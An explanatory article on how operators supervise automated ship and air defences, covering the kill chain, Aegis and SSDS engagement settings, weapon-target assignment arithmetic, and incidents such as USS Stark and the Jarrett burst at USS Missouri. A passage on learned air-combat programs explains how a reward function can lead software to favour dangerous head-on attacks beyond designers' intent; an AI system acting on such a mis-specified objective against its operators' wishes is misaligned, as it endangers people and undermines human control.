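# Human supervision of autonomous weapons in fast engagements, and outcomes that exceed the operator's intent

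## What does it mean to supervise a weapon that can fire on its own?

Some weapons can detect, select and fire at a target without a person approving the shot. Warships, air-defence batteries and armoured vehicles carry them mainly for protection against missiles, rockets, shells and aircraft, which can arrive before a crew has time to discuss them. A human operator watches the system work and can stop it. How much that supervision achieves depends a good deal on the stage of the attack at which the operator is involved and on what the settings already allow the system to do. The US Navy put its first Phalanx, a radar-directed gun of this kind, on a ship in 1980, decades before governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014.

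### The engagement sequence

Armed forces treat an attack as a sequence of steps, which the US military calls "detect-to-engage" or the "kill chain". A naval weapons textbook that the Federation of American Scientists hosts introduces students to it in the first chapter. The word "chain" is apt because an interruption at any stage can stop the attack, as *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain*, an article from the Naval Postgraduate School, explains. Services divide the sequence differently, but seven steps cover it:

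1. Detect: a radar or other sensor picks up an object.
2. Track: the system follows the object and keeps a record of its position, speed and assumed identity. That record is called a track.
3. Identify: the crew or the software judges whether the track is hostile, friendly or civilian.
4. Decide: a person, or a rule that a person programmed earlier, settles whether to attack.
5. Assign a weapon: the crew or the software matches the track with a particular missile or gun.
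6. Fire.
7. Assess: the sensors check whether the shot destroyed the target. If it did not, the system may fire again.

People and machines can split these steps in many ways. On Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, software merges data from several sensors into one track. In the basic arrangement that the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) describes, operators then select the weapon while the computer works out the timing and the point of intercept. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes Phalanx as the only close-in weapon in service that can run every step from search to kill assessment by itself.

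A person is *in the loop* when the weapon cannot fire until that person approves the engagement. A person is *on the loop* when the weapon detects targets and fires by itself unless that person stops it. An on-the-loop weapon will therefore fire if its supervisor is too distracted or uncertain to act, whereas an in-the-loop weapon would wait for approval.

*Out of the loop* means that nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, gives the example of CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979 that listened for hostile submarines and released a homing torpedo at them. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, rates its risk of hitting the wrong target as extremely low. Tight limits on place and target took the place of a supervisor. The mine ignored surface ships, no civilian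 objects operated at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields lay.

The same person can move between these positions during a single attack. An officer who approves the launch of a self-guiding missile is in the loop until it is launched and, if it has no data link, out of the loop from then on. Work describes a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds; approving or aborting each attack would take 40 operators.

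Asking which of the seven steps a person still controls at a given moment is more informative than relying on the official labels. Work calls a weapon semi-autonomous if a human chooses the target (or a specific group of targets) and then activates the weapon, and autonomous if the human activates the weapon and the weapon selects the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, uses a similar test. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting, lists the "critical functions" as selecting and attacking targets. At that meeting, however, a speaker from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called a gun system that can do both "semi-autonomous", and stressed that a commander decides when to switch it on and can switch it off.

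### The systems in service

Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, one of the rapid-fire guns and short-range missiles that form a ship's last defence. The Navy built these systems for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times" (Kunstmann, 2025, *Close-in Weapons Systems*). Against missiles and aircraft, Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of continuous fire. Aegis works on a larger scale. It links a ship's radars, computers and missiles, and the crew can set how much of the engagement sequence it runs unaided. Patriot is the US Army's land-based air and missile defence system. Both Aegis and Patriot have an automatic mode, in which they fire at anything that meets preset criteria unless a person intervenes.

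Iron Dome, the Israeli defence against short-range rockets, launches interceptors only at threats that its configuration ranks as high priority. A speaker at the ICRC meeting put its success rate near 90 per cent and said it had sometimes identified friendly aircraft as possible threats. The US military developed its counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM), a land-based Phalanx with its own network of radars and alarms, after its bases in Iraq came under fire. The system's computer receives constant updates on civilian and friendly flights and marks out zones where the gun may engage. Rounds that miss destroy themselves in the air. Active protection systems for vehicles work at the shortest range. Trophy, fitted to tanks, uses a radar to detect an incoming rocket-propelled grenade, calculates whether it would hit the vehicle and, if so, fires a burst of small metal balls at it.

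Someone at the meeting asked whether engagements this fast leave a human enough time to intervene. The speaker answered that C-RAM operates only for limited periods. That answer doesn't address how long a supervisor has to stop a wrong shot while the gun is live.

### Why armed forces automated their defences

The problem took its modern form in 1945, when Japanese pilots attacking the American fleet off Okinawa flew their aircraft into the ships. *The Most Difficult Antiaircraft Problem Yet Faced By the Fleet*, from the Naval History and Heritage Command, calls the tactic "grimly effective" despite the decline of Japan's air power. A kamikaze corrected its course all the way to impact, so gunners could not count on driving it off and had to destroy it quickly. An anti-ship missile poses much the same problem without the pilot, and Timenes (1970), in *Defense Against Kamikaze Attacks in World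 War II*, studied the raids for their relevance to missile defence. According to Pitrof (2025), in *The Kamikaze Throughline*, the Navy also learned from early failures against the kamikazes to engage threats as far from the fleet as possible, and it still organises its air defence on that principle. The close-in gun engages the threats that get past the outer defences.

Automation came in stages. Dobbins and Luke recount in *From Kamikaze to Aegis* that during the Second World War the Applied Physics Laboratory, founded in 1942 to do this work, developed a radio fuze that set off an anti-aircraft shell when it came near its target. The gunner no longer had to score a direct hit or guess the right moment for the burst. According to Work, the Okinawa raids and then the fear of atomic air attack pushed the American military to automate whole defence networks. The first was SAGE, which directed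 the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s. It combined reports from many radars, generated tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each intruder, and the operators then gave the order.

The Navy began work on a smaller shipboard version, the Naval Tactical Data System, in 1956. Its key sponsor, Admiral Arleigh Burke, wanted to speed up the fleet's reactions, according to the Defense Media Network. *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, a history of the project by Boslaugh, a retired Navy captain, also starts with the kamikazes, and its title suggests that not every officer welcomed the help.

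These early networks detected and tracked targets but left the decision to people. Over about thirty years, automation extended to firing weapons as well. Phalanx entered production in 1978, and in the 1980s Aegis and Patriot introduced automatic modes for saturation raids, in which more threats arrive at once than the crew can assess one by one. Crews could still take back control, and had good reason to when friendly aircraft were nearby.

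### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the central Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired a weapon. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp finished a formal investigation that June. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a redacted copy, which recounts the evening almost minute by minute.

The crew had known about the aircraft for nearly an hour. At about 20:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defence in his absence, to watch it closely. Stark's own radar picked it up at 20:58. At 21:03, with the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked permission to send a standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer told him to wait. Two minutes later the aircraft turned towards the ship, and nobody in the combat information centre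 noticed. The pilot launched his first missile at about 21:07. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which the crew first took for something on the surface. At about the same time, the tactical action officer noticed the turn, sent for the captain and had two warnings radioed to the pilot. The first missile struck at 21:09 and the second twenty to thirty seconds later.

Phalanx was in stand-by throughout. Its operator had left the room at about 20:50, and no one switched the gun to manual mode, let alone automatic.

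The attack on Stark clearly illustrates the case for automation. The missile took about two minutes to arrive, and the crew spent that time on the third step of the sequence, trying to establish who the pilot was and what he wanted. A gun in automatic mode could have fired without waiting for them to find out. According to a 1988 analysis in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, the officer should have switched Phalanx to automatic as soon as the Mirage turned towards the ship, and the gun might then have stopped both missiles if Stark had also turned broadside to them.

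It is uncertain whether Stark's Phalanx gun would have stopped the missiles. They came in near the edge of the gun's firing arc, and Stark held its course. The gun had an intermittent fault, which investigators later traced to a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for practice since 22 March. Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that Phalanx was not in complete working order, but that no evidence showed it could not have fired.

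Nor was it simple carelessness to keep the gun off automatic. Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that meant no harm, as the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reported. Iraqi aircraft counted as friendly at the time and flew over American warships every day. (He also said that the crew was switching the gun to automatic when the first missile hit. The investigation's finding that it stayed in stand-by contradicts him.)

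Sharp blamed people. His report concluded that the ship's combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended it without absorbing the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Brindel accepted that the watch had been deficient but held that the radars and electronics had not worked as advertised. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* contrasts that claim with the official findings. An encounter three days before the attack on the Stark supports Sharp. When an Iraqi Mirage approached the destroyer USS Coontz, the crew radioed for identification at 39 miles. While they waited for a reply, they turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys, and the pilot never turned towards them.

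Two minutes were too few for a crew that reacted only once the missile was in the air, but the eleven minutes since radar contact would probably have been enough for an alert one. Automatic mode protects against an inattentive watch, but while it is on, it endangers any friendly aircraft that looks like a threat.

### Order, intent and outcome

Suppose a homeowner asks a tree surgeon to take down a dead ash by the fence, and it falls on the neighbour's greenhouse. The homeowner's intent, meaning the purpose and limits behind the order, was to get rid of the tree without damaging anything around it. The tree surgeon obeyed the order to take down the tree, but the outcome, which included a smashed greenhouse, went well beyond that intent.

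The order "Engage that track" does not specify whether to use a missile or a gun, whether to fire now or in ten seconds, or where the fragments and stray rounds should come down. An officer who gives the order to an experienced gunner relies on the gunner to fill these gaps sensibly. An automated system fills them from its engagement rules, the conditions that people programmed in advance (Aegis crews call them "doctrine"). If those conditions omit something the officer cares about, the system can carry out the order exactly and still exceed the officer's intent.

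One of the experts at the ICRC meeting described a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack but complete freedom in how it reaches its target. It could drive through a village to reach the right target. This differs from an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against a person or object that the operator did not mean to attack. Brindel feared unintended engagements from Phalanx in automatic mode. A weapon can also attack at a time the operator did not intend. Work quotes the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy, which required weapons to complete engagements "in a time frame consistent with commander and operator intentions" or to break off or ask for further human input. The department never fielded LOCAAS, an experimental missile that searched an area for targets, because department leaders worried that the risk of unintended engagements would grow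 the longer it searched.

A supervisor on the loop therefore has to compare what the system is about to do with an intent that nobody has fully written into it. The standard of "meaningful human control" concerns whether a person can do that well enough to be responsible for the result. It requires people to have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to bear that responsibility. The standard is disputed. The ICRC found that government experts broadly agreed that humans must keep control over the use of force, but were much less clear about what type of control, or how much.

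## How does an automated defence choose between guns and missiles?

An automated defence chooses between guns and missiles mostly by elimination. The software ranks the tracks by how soon each could reach the ship, rules out every weapon that cannot hit a given track or is not ready to fire, and picks from the rest. If several weapons remain, it can follow a fixed order of preference or compare scores. The crew has influenced all of this beforehand through the engagement rules, so when a supervisor sees a gun turn towards a drone, that movement results from choices people made hours or months earlier.

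Some of the fullest public descriptions of an automated defence are of the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), which American aircraft carriers and amphibious ships carry in place of Aegis. According to *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001), the operators first enter the conditions for semi-automatic and automatic engagement. The ship's sensors then pick up incoming missiles as they cross the horizon, and the computer merges the measurements into tracks, evaluates the threats, assigns weapons and works out where to aim. Meanwhile, the operators monitor the rules and their status.

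SSDS handled both missiles and guns from the start. When the Navy demonstrated the concept on USS Whidbey Island in 1993, the software supported weapon assignments for the Phalanx gun and the Rolling Airframe Missile (RAM), a small short-range missile. The current version, SSDS Mk 2, also controls the larger Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile (ESSM), according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office.

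### Ranking the tracks

Threat evaluation relies heavily on the time left before impact, along with an estimate of what the object is, because distance alone is a poor guide to danger. A drone 3 km away flying at 50 metres a second and a missile 18 km away flying at 300 metres a second would both take a minute to reach the ship.

Calfee (2003), in *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*, lists the clues that go into that estimate. Calfee, a Navy lieutenant, interviewed air-defence experts and built a computer model of a cruiser's watch team. His simulated officers judge an aircraft by its altitude, speed, course, point of origin, radar emissions, and responses to a radio warning and an electronic "friend or foe" query. They look first at contacts that are new, close and approaching.

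On a real Aegis ship, software does part of this sorting. Calfee describes rules that send the friend-or-foe query automatically, rules that classify a track by its height, speed and course (crews typically use these to pick out airliners), and rules that remove probable clutter before it appears on a screen. None of these rules fires a weapon, but they influence which tracks look hostile and which ones the operators see at all, so a mistake here carries through to the choice of weapon.

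An automatic system also has to avoid shooting at nothing. Radars produce false tracks, and a gun or missile that reacted to each of them would be useless. Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001), in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration*, explain how the designers dealt with this. The system gives each track a quality score, which starts at

$$Q = \log_{10}\frac{1}{E[N_f]}$$

where $E[N_f]$ is the number of false tracks that the software would expect per hour in those conditions. A score of 4 corresponds to one false track in 10,000 hours, a little over a year. A score of 6 corresponds to one in about 114 years.

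The score then moves with each sweep of the radar. When a new detection arrives near the predicted position, the software estimates the chance that it belongs there only by coincidence:

$$P_{fa} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{A}{G}\right)^{N}$$

Here $A$ is the size of the window in which the software looks for the object, $G$ is the size of the whole region it is watching and $N$ is the number of detections in that region per sweep. If the window takes up a thousandth of the region, the chance of a coincidence is roughly 5 per cent with 50 detections. With 500 it is 39 per cent, so the new detection is much weaker evidence that the track is real. A detection therefore raises the score faster in a quiet patch of sky than in a crowded one, and a missed detection lowers it.

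SSDS can engage automatically only after the score passes a threshold in the engagement rules. Crews can set a lower "quick reaction" threshold when conditions allow. According to Thomas and colleagues, the average time between false engagements must be much longer than the system's expected life.

That requirement only guards against engaging objects that do not exist. It does not protect a friendly helicopter, whose score rises the more clearly the radar detects it. Friendly aircraft depend on a separate identification step, in which SSDS queries an aircraft it is about to engage. It sends at least three queries if there is time, spaced so that a brief loss of radio reception does not block them all. This does not help a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed, because it cannot reply.

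### Ruling weapons out

Each layer of a ship's defences covers its own band of distances, so a track may be too far away for one weapon and too close for another. It may be beyond a gun's maximum range, or inside the minimum range at which a missile can arm and steer in time to hit.

A missile launched vertically has to climb, turn towards the target and find it before it can do any damage. Thomas and colleagues describe a version of this problem for RAM. When the missile homes on heat alone, it cannot detect the target after launch until its infrared sensor begins to search, so the ship has to aim it accurately beforehand and set how wide an area it will scan.

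Suppose, for illustration, that a defending missile needs three seconds and one kilometre of flight before it can hit anything. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 150 metres in that time, so the crew must launch while it is still more than 1.15 km away. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 900 metres, so the crew must launch while it is more than 1.9 km away. If they hesitate for five seconds, the anti-ship missile comes 1.5 km closer. Hesitation can therefore leave the gun as the only option without anyone having chosen it.

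The choice also depends on the direction of the threat, because the ship's own structure blocks each weapon over part of the horizon. A weapon may also be unready because it is empty, broken, busy, or in stand-by, as the gun on USS Stark was. The Seasparrow missiles that Thomas and colleagues describe home on radar energy that the ship's illuminators bounce off the target. Each illuminator can follow only one target at a time, so a ship with a full launcher may still have no illuminator free for another target.

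Crews need to know how the choice of weapon changes when equipment fails. A Navy specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires combat-system manuals to cover manual, semi-automatic and automatic "threat-to-weapon pairing", and pairing "under casualty conditions", meaning when part of the system is not working.

Often only one weapon is left after all this. If two or more remain, the computer has to pick one and stick with it. Radar measurements jump about, and software that recalculated the choice at every jump might switch between missile and gun without firing either. To keep assignments from fluctuating wildly, SSDS schedules engagements using data smoothed by a tracking filter that Thomas and colleagues call "deliberately sluggish". The schedule therefore presumably adapts a little late when a target does something unexpected. A more responsive filter points the illuminator at the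 target.

The scheduling software also changes over a ship's life. DOT&E reports that the Navy is developing a new SSDS baseline with major changes to the engagement rules and weapon-scheduling algorithms, which the Navy hopes will make ships more likely to survive. A crew that has learned from experience which weapon its system tends to select may have to relearn this after an update.

### The four Aegis settings

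On an Aegis ship, the crew decides how far the computer may carry an engagement. There are four settings.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object and carries out the crew's commands | Pick the track, direct the engagement and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide whether to engage, and fire |
| Auto SM | Prepares the engagement up to the point of firing | Fire |
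| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the criteria | Nothing, but a person can stop it |

The name "Auto SM" is a little misleading, because the missile (SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main anti-aircraft weapon) stays in its launcher until someone acts. A person is in the loop in the first three settings and on the loop only in Auto-Special, the setting that matches the general term "automatic mode".

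According to Calfee, the two automatic missile rules are meant to cut reaction time and human error once an aircraft or missile fits the watch team's definition of a dangerous, imminent threat. Depending on how the team has programmed them, they either prepare the missiles so that a sailor only has to press the button, or complete the engagement automatically. He thinks they help most against a threat that approaches very fast or that the ship detects late.

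A crew can use different settings for different tracks at the same time. Each engagement rule ties a description of a track to a setting, and several rules can be active together. One rule might apply Auto SM to aircraft, where a person has some time to look, while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles. An officer at one console can then be in the loop for one track and on the loop for the track next to it.

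Suppose a rule applies Auto-Special to any track that is below 50 metres, faster than 250 metres a second, within 20 km, heading for the ship and unresponsive when queried. These conditions describe a sea-skimming missile quite well, but they also fit a friendly jet returning low and fast with a dead transponder. The captain who approved the rule meant it for missiles, but the computer checks only the five conditions, so it would apply Auto-Special to the jet too.

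Crews usually write these rules months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. The crews sort the rules into packages, some for ordinary conditions, when there is time to examine each contact, and others for saturation. In an emergency, the crew can activate a whole package with one button. Testing the packages together beforehand matters because rules that look sensible on their own may overlap.

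Whitely uses a fictional night attack on three amphibious ships to describe how the equivalent settings on SSDS should work. The ships' officers enter the defensive rules earlier in the evening. When the missiles come, the officers evaluate the targets, engage first in semi-automatic mode and switch to full automatic for the last kills. One ship is not connected to the others' data network, and it survives because its own system launches a RAM automatically. The scenario comes from a planning document and nothing in it goes wrong, so it is evidence of what the designers wanted rather than of how the system performs. It shows that they expected crews to change the level of automation during a single action lasting under five minutes.

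Besides firing guns or missiles, a ship can jam an incoming missile's radar or lure the missile away with decoys. Navies call this "soft kill", and they call destroying the missile "hard kill". In *Integrated Electronic Warfare Systems aboard the United States Navy 21st Century Warship* (2009), Andrews, Artelt and colleagues proposed letting software choose between soft kill, hard kill and a combination of both. They simulated attacks with different delays for human involvement, including four and six seconds, and concluded that a ship can tolerate only a few seconds of delay. For the most demanding scenario, they recommended that the system let the operator only veto the response or allow it to continue.

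Under that design, the operator no longer picks the response. A supervisor who dislikes the gun but would accept a decoy can't select the decoy, and has to choose between the gun and no defence, at least for the moment. The finding comes from a student project that used estimated human reaction times, so the exact number of seconds is less reliable than the general point that a veto is quicker than a choice because it carries less information.

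### Scoring the alternatives

Textbooks treat the choice as a problem in optimisation called the weapon-target assignment problem. The aim is to minimise the damage that the defender should expect from threats that get through:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_i V_i \prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $i$ numbers the threats and $j$ numbers the types of weapon. The value $V_i$ is the damage that threat $i$ would do if it arrived, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one shot from weapon $j$ destroys threat $i$. The plan assigns a whole number of shots, $x_{ij}$, from weapon $j$ to threat $i$, and the total for each weapon cannot exceed the shots available. The product $\prod$ multiplies the chances that each shot fails, which gives the chance that the threat survives all of them. The sum $\sum$ adds up the expected damage over all the threats.

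Calfee's simulation uses probabilities that he assigned rather than measured in combat. A ship-launched missile intercepts with probability 0.7, and the ship fires two at a time. Both miss with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If the ship then fires two more, the target survives all four with a probability of about 0.8 per cent. Phalanx, with an intercept probability of 0.5, halves that to about 0.4 per cent. This multiplication is valid only if the shots fail independently. If all four missiles depend on the same faulty track, they may well all miss for the same reason, and the target's real chance of survival is much higher.

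Suppose, with invented numbers, that two drones are approaching a ship that has one missile and one burst of gunfire left. Drone A is 3 km away and drone B is 0.8 km away. Each would do 10 units of damage. The missile hits A with probability 0.8 but cannot hit B, which is inside its minimum range. The gun hits A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.5.

If the ship fires the missile at A and the gun at B, the expected loss is 10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7. If it does the reverse, the expected loss is 9 + 10 = 19, because the gun will probably miss A and the missile cannot hit B, which is inside its minimum range. The table of probabilities records that limit as a zero, so choosing the lower expected loss gives the sensible assignment.

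Now suppose a merchant ship is behind drone B, and gunfire in that direction has an expected harm of 6 units, measured on the same scale as damage to the warship.

| Plan | Loss if the objective ignores the merchant ship | Loss if it counts the merchant ship |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missile at A, gun at B | 7 | 13 |
| Missile at A, gun silent | 12 | 12 |
| Missile and gun both at A | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Gun at A, missile at B | 19 | 19 |

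Counting the harm to the merchant ship makes firing the gun at B worse than leaving B alone. (Turning the gun on A as well is slightly better still, provided nobody is behind A.) If the objective omits the merchant ship, the system chooses the gun every time. Its arithmetic is correct, so a supervisor investigating the choice would find no malfunction.

The result also depends on the number someone chooses for the harm. If it were 4 instead of 6, the total for firing the gun at B would be 11, and that would again be the best plan. There is no neutral way to decide how many units of damage to a warship equal a given risk to a merchant crew, and the person who decides may be a programmer or planner who will never see the engagement. One alternative is to forbid gunfire toward the merchant ship, as the system does for a blocked firing arc. Nobody then has to assign a number to the crew's risk,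 but the ban applies even when that risk is tiny and the drone is about to kill people on the warship.

Real systems don't necessarily solve this sum. Ten shots and ten threats already allow ten billion assignments, so practical software needs shortcuts. The formula also describes a single moment, whereas a real engagement involves firing, checking the result and firing again, and deciding whether to save a missile for a threat that hasn't appeared yet. Thomas and colleagues list the engagement decision in the SSDS design as happening "via doctrine", meaning that rules entered by people determine whether the system engages, and the calculations match weapons to targets within those rules. The specification for Navy manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes much the same arrangement, in which people manually enter doctrine that adjusts and selects the system's automated reactions.

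### USS Thomas Hudner, June 2025

A real engagement resembles the two-drone example. USS Thomas Hudner, an Aegis destroyer, arrived off Israel in June 2025 to help defend it against Iranian ballistic missiles. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel in June* (2025) describes the ship's first night of combat operations, 15 June.

Several unidentified drones circled the ship at 7,500 feet. Most kept their distance, but one eventually dropped several thousand feet and accelerated towards the destroyer. The crew manoeuvred evasively to find out what it was doing, then assumed it was hostile. The combat system engaged it with an ESSM, which hit it less than a mile away. The hit revealed a second drone close behind the first, already inside the minimum range of the ship's missiles. According to the article, the combat system "decided" to use the 5-inch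 deck gun, and the third shot destroyed the drone a few hundred feet from the ship.

The missiles' minimum range is enough to explain why the system used a gun, since it left the ship with only the deck gun and any other close-in weapons that could be aimed at the target. Most destroyers of this class also carry Phalanx, a smaller gun that USS Gravely used against a Houthi missile in January 2024. Naval News does not say why Hudner's system used the larger gun instead.

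The only source for the account is a Navy official who spoke anonymously. The captain's summary of the ship's record, quoted in the article, mentions Houthi drones in 2023 and ballistic missiles in 2025 but not these two drones. A photograph shows four drone silhouettes among the ship's painted kill markings, but according to the article, not all of them date from the operation off Israel. These gaps cast little doubt on the engagement itself, but they leave the official's wording as the only evidence of how the ship came to use the gun.

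"The combat management system decided" could mean that the system was in an automatic setting and fired without approval, that it recommended the gun and an operator agreed, or that its operators made the decision themselves. The article does not give the control setting. Operators select the weapon in the basic Aegis arrangement, which suggests a human choice. Calfee also ties the automatic weapons rules to surface-to-air missiles, so it is unclear which of them would let Aegis fire a deck gun on its own.

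The article also does not claim that anyone had ordered a missile against the second drone. If nobody did, the system did not override an order. The crew presumably wanted the drone stopped before it hit the ship, and the gun stopped it. In this reported engagement, the combat system chose a gun when its missiles were useless, as its designers would want.

Evidence that a system overrode an order would have to show that an officer ordered one weapon and that the system fired another without anyone's approval. The Hudner report shows neither, and Stark fired no weapons. A combat system could make such a substitution if its rules allowed it to reassign a target after an order, but neither engagement shows that one has.

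### Tactics that software learns

People wrote the rules for all the naval systems described so far. Software can also learn its tactics by trial and error, and the clearest examples come from air combat. In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly plays a simulated task and receives points according to a formula called the reward function. It gradually shifts towards whatever earns the most points, without anyone having to tell it how to fight.

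In August 2020, the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a contest of such programs called the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered simulated F-16s that could fight only with guns. The winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in the simulator, five fights to none. It won largely with head-on gun attacks, in which the two aircraft race towards each other and the program fires just before they pass. Air Force training rules discourage these attacks because the aircraft can easily collide, but a collision in the simulator endangered nobody.

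The contest favoured the software more than a real fight would have. The program received the other aircraft's exact position, which no real sensor provides, and it could aim in a fraction of a second, more precisely than any human could. These advantages gave it a good chance of succeeding in a head-on pass, which the pilot had spent a career learning to avoid.

The reward function determines which attack a program learns to favour. In a hypothetical example, a program gains 1 point for shooting down its opponent and loses 1 point for being shot down. A head-on attack wins 60 per cent of fights and loses 30 per cent, while manoeuvring behind the opponent wins 40 per cent and loses 20 per cent, with the rest ending in draws. The head-on attack earns 0.3 points on average and the attack from behind 0.2, so training will favour the head-on attack.

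The designers could subtract 0.15 points for each dangerously close pass. The head-on attack then earns only 0.15, and the program learns to get behind its opponent. But the penalty won't prevent head-on attacks when the odds are good enough. Against a weaker opponent, a head-on attack might win 80 per cent of the time and lose 10 per cent, which leaves 0.55 points after the penalty. If the attack from behind wins 60 per cent and loses 10 per cent, it earns 0.5, so the program goes back to flying straight at people. The merchant ship behind drone B raised the same problem, but in that case a person had written down the harm, whereas this behaviour comes out of training and the designers may only discover it by watching.

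A flat ban on close passes would be more predictable, but it would also take away a manoeuvre that a pilot might want in a war to avoid being shot down. Whether the designers should choose a ban depends on what the program is for, and a program trained for one purpose doesn't detect when someone begins to use it for another.

DARPA and the Air Force later tested learned tactics in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly. Programs using such tactics first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit, ready to take over, but DARPA reported that they did not have to during the dogfights. The aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other, including in nose-to-nose passes, and neither fired a weapon. In these flights the programs had to follow the training rules, because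 a collision would have killed the people on board.

Later tests have moved from guns to missiles. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let a program called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter in mock engagements beyond visual range. The program signalled to a safety pilot on board when to fire. That December, according to Boeing, an uncrewed MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile over Australia after the crew of an accompanying command aircraft authorised the shot.

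In both tests a person decided whether to fire. On the Gripen, though, the program had already chosen the position, the angle and when to signal the pilot. If its reward function penalises closing with the enemy too lightly, the pilot will see the consequences only when the aircraft is already close, with fewer weapons available and less time to choose between them.

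## How can the result go beyond what the operator ordered or meant?

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) counts any departure from what the operator intended as a failure, whether the cause is a faulty part, a software bug, enemy interference, unfamiliar surroundings or a crew mistake. He judges the risk by how likely such a departure is and how much damage the weapon can do before someone corrects it. This "damage potential" grows with the delay. If a supervisor takes three seconds to stop a Phalanx firing 3,000 rounds a minute, it fires 150 rounds in that time.

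The known cases differ in where the engagement sequence went wrong. The system may misidentify an object and fire at the wrong one, or misjudge the effect of its fire and keep shooting after it has stopped the target. If a rule is too broad, the system can attack things that the people who wrote the rule never meant it to attack. A weapon can also break, or hit the right target but scatter metal over other people.

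### Firing at the wrong object

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was bombarding Iraqi forces in Kuwait, with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles away. The Iraqis had anti-ship missiles ashore, and Jarrett's Phalanx gun was in automatic mode. When Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that gives a missile's radar a false target, the Phalanx fired a short burst at the chaff and hit Missouri.

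The official record of this is the US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of an inquiry into soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the ship. Most had lost their energy and left only dents, but one went through thin steel and crossed a guest cabin without hitting anyone. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)* describes that morning's missile attack on Missouri in detail but does not mention that rounds hit the ship.

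Accounts differ on when the burst happened. The US Department of Defense places it during the morning attack, when the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it in the afternoon, after Gloucester had left. In this account, another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships of a probable missile, and Missouri launched chaff in response. If so, Jarrett's gun fired when no missile was in the air. The afternoon version is more detailed, and it fits the article's statement that the morning missile never came within range of Jarrett's gun, but it is a magazine's reconstruction and contradicts the official record.

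The Department of Defense wrote that the gun "malfunctioned" but identified no fault. "Malfunctioned" may be the wrong word, because if the chaff met the preset criteria, the gun did what automatic mode permits. Neither account explains why the software would have classified a cloud of metal strips as an approaching threat. The crew had switched to automatic mode to stop missiles, but the gun hit the ship next to them. A quick burst leaves the crew no time to veto it. A ban on firing towards Missouri would have prevented the hit however the software classified the chaff, although it would also have left a gap in Jarrett's defences.

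In June 1996, during the multinational RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6E Intruder from the carrier USS Independence was towing a practice target for a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. The gun shot down the aircraft instead of hitting the target. Both men on board ejected, and a boat from Yugiri picked them up within minutes. The pilot "couldn't believe he was alive", his wife said in the Los Angeles Times' *Pilot Downed by Japan Amazed at Survival, Wife Says* (1996).

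The Japanese investigation blamed human error for the downing of the U.S. Navy plane. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain failed to notice the mistake. Earlier, in The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), a Japanese official had raised the possibility of mechanical failure, and others had said that the gun's programming should have made it unable to hit the plane.

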